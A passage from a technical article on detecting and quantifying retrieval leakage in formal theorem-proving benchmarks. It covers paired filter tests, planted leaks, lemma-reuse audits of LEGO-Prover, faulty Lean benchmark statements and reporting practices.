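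The formula assumes that the leaked targets are as hard as the rest. If they aren't, *p* in the second line has to be the rate at which the prover would have solved the leaked targets without the leak. The inflation is 2.5 points if it would have solved 70% of them, and 8.5 points if it would have solved 10%.

The value of *q* depends on the prover and on the leaked material. Wang and colleagues recorded what their web-search agent would have answered before and after it found a page with the answer. Its accuracy rose from 8% to 90% on MedQA but only from 8% to 48% on the harder MedXpertQA, so *q* can be well below 100%. The "before" figures are too low to use for *p*, because the researchers counted the agent as wrong whenever it had not yet given an answer. Stronger models may also make better use of leaks. In *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024)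 found that larger models gained more from contaminated training data when they still had room to improve.

### Telling a leak from chance

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a solve rate, a measure of how far it would typically vary if the tester drew other theorems of the same kind:

```
SE = sqrt( p·(1 - p) / n )
```

With 500 theorems and a solve rate of 40%, the standard error of the solve rate is 2.2 points, and the 95% confidence interval is about 4.3 points either way. The standard error of the difference between scores on two different sets of 500 theorems is about 3.1 points, so even a gap of 5.5 points could be due to chance. A leak in 3% of the targets would add less than two points.

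Theorems from the same file are related, which makes the uncertainty larger. Questions in DROP, a reading test, are similarly grouped by passage, and the standard error tripled when Miller took that grouping into account.

Running the same theorems twice, with the filter on and then off, detects much more. In the example, 50 of the 500 targets are leaked. If success with the leak is unrelated to success without it, their results should look roughly like this:

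| | Solved with filter off | Failed with filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with filter on | 19 | 1 |
| Failed with filter on | 28 | 2 |

If the prover always gives the same result on the same prompt, its results on the other 450 theorems don't change. McNemar's test, which *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) uses to compare two models, uses only the 29 theorems whose results changed. If the filter made no difference, each result would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 28 to 1 would occur about once in nine million tests.

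Real provers vary from run to run, which makes the test much weaker. In Ye and colleagues' study of retrieved proofs, about 28% of results switched between solved and unsolved when the model saw eight relevant proofs. If the other 450 theorems switched that often by chance, about 62 would change each way, and the split would be 90 to 63. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time.

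Repeated attempts reduce this noise. With five attempts per theorem in each condition, the standard error of the difference in the example falls from about 2.5 points to 1.4. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that variation between runs usually adds more noise to such comparisons than the choice of questions does. On a benchmark of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by 11 points for a significant result without pairing, by 8 points with pairing, and by 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging over repeated attempts. Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls its randomness, would also reduce variation between runs, but Miller advises against it because it changes the behavior under test.

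A tester can save most of this effort by rerunning only the theorems whose prompts the filter changed. If the prover retrieves once per theorem, the other prompts are identical with and without the filter, so any difference in their results is due to chance. In the example, 50 theorems remain, and the prover solves 20 of them with the filter and 47 without it. This shortcut does not work for an agent that searches repeatedly, because one changed result can alter all its later queries.

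The unchanged prompts are still useful as a null test, a comparison in which the true difference is zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test on two samples from the same model. If a leak test shows a difference on the unchanged prompts, something is wrong with the test.

Testers who compare many conditions also need to allow for false alarms. Five conditions give ten pairs, and ten independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Mandujano Reyes (2026) recommends combining paired results with a correction for the number of comparisons in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*.

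### Turning retrieval off or making it random

Turning retrieval off measures everything that retrieval adds, both legitimate help and leaked proofs, so a large drop in the score is weak evidence of a leak, as Rango's large drop under the order rule showed. A small drop doesn't rule out a leak, because irrelevant material in the prompt can lower the score and offset part of the gain.

The score without retrieval can also be a sign of training contamination, though a less clear one than in question answering. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026) tested three language models on question-answering benchmarks without the documents that contain the answers. The models got 31% to 78% right, so they probably knew many answers already. On newly generated questions, GPT-5's accuracy without documents fell to 1.4% in one case. A prover that solves 40% of its targets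 without retrieval may have memorized some proofs, but it may also be good at proving theorems.

Comparing retrieved proofs with random proofs from the same corpus separates the effect of relevant proofs from the effect of seeing any proofs at all. The random proofs show the model the library's syntax and style, and the tester can match their length to keep the prompts similar in size. But as in Ye and colleagues' study, this comparison cannot separate leaks from legitimate help, because both come from relevant proofs.

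### Turning the filter off

The filter test is more direct because retrieval stays on in both conditions. El Lahib and colleagues made a similar comparison for forecasting, where a leak is a web page from after the event. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The model scored 0.10 with leaky documents and 0.24 without them. Answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would score 0.25, so nearly all of the model's apparent skill may have come from the leak.

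The filter test measures only the leaks that the filter catches. A near-duplicate that passes the filter helps the prover in both conditions, so the score difference does not include its effect. If the filter is too broad and also removes a useful earlier lemma, the test wrongly counts the loss of that lemma as leakage. Someone therefore has to read at least a sample of the removed items.

Many testers instead drop the flagged theorems and recalculate the score from existing results, which is cheaper. Singh and colleagues call the difference between the full score and the score on the clean subset the "estimated performance gain". It equals the inflation only if the flagged and unflagged items are equally hard:

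```
estimated gain = L·(q - p_unflagged)
true inflation = L·(q - p_flagged)
```

Suppose that a prover scores 45.5% on the full benchmark and 40% after the tester drops the flagged tenth. The prover must have solved 95% of the flagged theorems. The estimated gain is 5.5 points, but the true inflation depends on how many flagged theorems it would have solved without the leak:

| Solve rate on flagged theorems without the leak | True inflation |
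|---|---|
| 10% | 8.5 points |
| 40% | 5.5 points |
| 70% | 2.5 points |
| 95% | 0 points |

In the last row, the flagged theorems are easier than the rest. This is plausible for formal libraries, where short standard facts tend to have many near-duplicates. Dropping the flagged theorems leaves a harder test, so the score falls even if the prover never copied anything.

Differences in difficulty between groups of questions can also outweigh the effect of a leak. Wang and colleagues assume that the groups they compare are equally hard, but on MedQA their agent scored 88% when its search results included a suspicious web address and 93% otherwise. Leakage would not lower the score, so the agent probably searched more on harder questions and so retrieved more suspicious addresses.

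Singh and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons show only correlation. They also use the estimated gain to choose between methods of flagging contaminated items, assuming that a better method shows a larger gain. That assumption is risky because a method that mostly flags easy questions will also show a large gain.

Rerunning the flagged theorems with the leaked material removed avoids the problem because the theorems stay the same. When that is impossible, the tester can report both scores and describe the second as a score on a different test.

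### Planting the target proof

A tester can also create leaks on purpose. The simplest version has three steps:

1. Choose 100 targets at random and add their reference proofs to the corpus.
2. Run retrieval with the filter on and count the planted proofs that reach a prompt.
3. Turn the filter off, confirm that the proofs reach the prompts, and measure the solve rate.

The second step tests the filter and the third estimates *q*. The formula requires the targets to be about as hard as the others, and they should be, because the tester chose them at random. If *q* is 95%, its standard error is 2.2 percentage points. If the filter stops all 100 proofs, it could still miss up to 3% of similar leaks, at 95% confidence.

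Exact copies are the easiest leaks to catch, and a filter that stops all of them may still miss every other kind. For `rev_rev`, the tester should therefore also plant the theorem under another name, the stored proof state after the induction, and a corollary that cites the theorem.

Planting leaks can help correct a count of the real ones, though it does not provide that count by itself. If a search of the prompts finds 80% of the planted leaks and 40 real ones, the true number of real leaks is probably about 50, provided they resemble the planted ones.

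*CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) checks for training contamination by comparing a model's accuracy on a published question with its accuracy on two private rewrites. This audit found no sign of contamination in five open models. Opoku and Banahene then planted a leak by training four models on the exact wording of 100 arithmetic problems. Compared with problems left out of the training, accuracy rose by 25 points on the original wording and by 19 points on rewrites the models had never seen. The audit detects only the difference between these gains, about six points, so it misses about 76% of the leak's effect (95% interval 50% to 113%).

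Opoku and Banahene's rule for declaring a model contaminated was even less sensitive, flagging a planted ten-point advantage in only 5% to 11% of audits. They acknowledge that the clean results for the five open models are therefore much weaker evidence than they appear.

### Did the prover use what it retrieved?

Comparing generated proofs with the retrieved ones can show whether the model used the retrieved proofs, although short proofs may match by chance. If a generated proof closely matches the reference proof and nothing in the prompt resembles it, the model may have memorized the reference proof in training.

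Studies of LEGO-Prover show how to make such comparisons carefully. LEGO-Prover turns informal proofs into Isabelle proofs and builds its own library of lemmas. One part of the system attempts the problems, while another proves and revises lemmas that later attempts can retrieve. Its developers reported a solve rate of 50% on MiniF2F, up from 39.3%, and attributed much of the improvement to the reusable lemmas.

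In *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) first searched the successful proofs for the text or name of each retrieved lemma. Of 189 successful proofs with GPT-4o-mini, 13 contained a retrieved lemma word for word and 47 contained the name of one. Only one lemma's name appeared in more than one proof, and the repeat was in a faulty step that the system later replaced.

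To catch edited copies, they also measured how much of a lemma survives in a proof:

```
soft_use(lemma, proof) = |LCS(lemma, proof)| / |lemma|
```

The longest common subsequence (LCS) of two texts is the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. The Isabelle proof of `rev_rev` has six words if split at spaces. A copy that uses `ys` in place of `xs` keeps five of them and scores 5/6, or 0.83, although a search for exact copies would miss it. An independent proof by induction and `auto` would score just as high, so the measure needs a comparison group.

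The researchers used two such groups: lemmas that LEGO-Prover had written but not retrieved, and unrelated lemmas from a public Isabelle archive. At high similarity, retrieved lemmas matched at least one proof more often than either group did. But retrieved lemmas were no more likely than unretrieved ones to match two or more proofs. LEGO-Prover was using its lemmas, but each was useful for only one problem.

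One such lemma gives a formula for the product of 2^(2^k) + 3^(2^k) over all *k* below *n*. It scored 0.96 because the final proof reproduced it almost exactly. LEGO-Prover had written the lemma itself while working on the problem, but in a leak audit the match would look like a copied answer. An auditor therefore also needs to know where each retrieved item came from.

If the lemmas were not reusable, something else had to explain LEGO-Prover's higher score. LEGO-Prover used about six times as much computing per attempt as the baseline, Draft-Sketch-Prove, and 14 times as much with o3-mini. *Is This LLM Library Learning?* (Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with more models and reduced LEGO-Prover's attempts until both systems used roughly the same amount of computing.

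| Model | Share of MiniF2F test set | Baseline | LEGO-Prover, original budget | LEGO-Prover, baseline's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini | 10% | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 10% | 20.8% | 30.6% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 8.2% | 29.0% | 15.7% |

LEGO-Prover's advantage disappeared for GPT-4o, o3-mini and Qwen3-14B. These results come from small samples: a tenth of the test set is only about 24 problems, so one problem changes the score by about four percentage points. With GPT-4o-mini, LEGO-Prover was already behind, and it scored far below its developers' published result with an older model. The researchers found no sign that their prompts caused this, but something in the setup may still have lowered its score.

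LEGO-Prover stayed ahead at equal cost only with Llama 3.1. The researchers therefore blocked the sharing of lemmas between problems and left the rest of the system running. It solved 30.9% of problems without sharing and 29.0% with it, so reuse across problems did not explain the lead.

They also found that the released code loads every MiniF2F test problem into the database of the component that writes lemmas, even when the test covers only a sample of the problems. Blocking access to these entries slowed LEGO-Prover in a small trial. The extra access probably helped LEGO-Prover in the tests on samples, so the finding that it lost its advantage there is more convincing.

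The two other systems in the later study, TroVE and AgentOptimizer, write Python functions to solve mathematical problems. Both reused their functions, though TroVE's were mostly trivial. On algebra problems with Llama 3.1, TroVE scored 36.3%, plain prompting scored 34.6%, and plain prompting with a budget similar to TroVE's scored 40.1%. With an older model, TroVE kept a small lead on some subjects. On geometry problems with GPT-4o, AgentOptimizer scored 64.2% and cost $11.22, while its baseline scored 66.3% and cost $1.28.

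Retrieval can raise the score through extra computing alone, even without useful lemmas or leaked proofs. Tests that turn off retrieval or a filter should therefore give both conditions the same compute budget.

### When the theorem statement is at fault

A surprisingly high score can also come from faulty theorem statements. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (June 2026), Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman checked 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, including MiniF2F, ProofNet and CombiBench. Their programs raised 4,833 warnings in about 10,000 problems, and 398 of the warnings came with a machine-checked demonstration of the defect, such as a counterexample. Many of the other warnings may be harmless, and the totals count some problems several times because the versions overlap.

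Some faults make a theorem easier to prove. One MiniF2F problem asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where equality holds, but several versions of the Lean statement omit the second part. An early CombiBench statement assumed that no number below *N* is a period of a certain sequence. Lean counts 0 as a period of every sequence, so the assumption was false, and a prover could derive the theorem from the contradiction without doing any combinatorics.

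Other faults make a theorem impossible to prove. A CombiBench problem about 997 points in a plane originally lacked the condition that the points be distinct, which made the claim false. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements and tested two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals, but DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three of the corrected statements and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. Correcting overly weak statements in ProofNet instead lowered the solve rates of the provers they tested.

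Errors in proof checking can also raise a score. Before version 4.20, a bug in Lean let some proofs that used `apply?` appear successful although the kernel had never checked them. At least three published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug.

Even without retrieval, a prover can solve a target theorem by citing the theorem itself. Benchmark files usually end each unproved theorem with `sorry`, and Lean then lets later code in the same session cite it as if it had been proved. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend declaring such theorems with `proof_wanted`, which does not make them available to cite, and checking which axioms each finished proof depends on.

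If a weak prover solves an olympiad problem in one line, a tester should check whether the formal statement is trivial before blaming retrieval. The filter test is less vulnerable to faulty statements because trivial ones stay easy and impossible ones stay unsolved whether the filter is on or off, so neither creates a false difference between the two scores.

### What outsiders need to see

A solve rate and a sentence saying that the researchers removed leaks give outsiders nothing to check. They need at least the following:

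| What to publish | What it allows others to do |
|---|---|
| Exact versions of the corpus, benchmark and proof assistant | Rebuild the search index and look for the targets in it |
| The exclusion rules, preferably as code | Plant proofs and see which ones get through |
| The items retrieved for each theorem, and the final prompts | Look for leaks and estimate *L* |
| The number of items each rule removed, and the theorems affected | Choose theorems for a filter test |
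| All generated proofs, including failures, with the computing cost | Pair the results, look for copying and compare equal budgets |

A benchmark's name alone doesn't identify its version. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list several widely used versions of MiniF2F with different corrections, and note that papers often don't specify the version.

*SurveyLens* (2026) is a benchmark that compares literature surveys written by AI systems with human-written ones, which the systems could find while working. An audit confirmed leakage in 2 of 200 outputs from plain language models, 46 of 665 from specialized survey writers and 93 of 197 from research agents. Excluding these cases did not change the order of the three groups on one measure of how well the references matched. However, it removed nearly half of the agents' outputs, so the groups may no longer have covered comparable topics.

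Summary statistics about a filter are less informative. *ThinkRetrieve* (2026) reports the similarity between each test question in two mathematics benchmarks and its nearest neighbor in the filtered corpus. The highest similarity is 0.898, and the paper concludes that no near-duplicates remain. But the filter removes everything above 0.90, so the maximum would be below 0.90 whether or not near-duplicates remained. On one of the benchmarks, about 50 of the 500 questions have a neighbor above 0.88. Publishing those pairs would let readers judge whether any are the same problem.

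LEGO-Prover's developers published their logs, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues could repeat their search for reused lemmas on the original runs, even though the model used in those runs was no longer available. They found that, among 339 lemmas retrieved for successful proofs in one test run, the system had reused one word for word and two by name.
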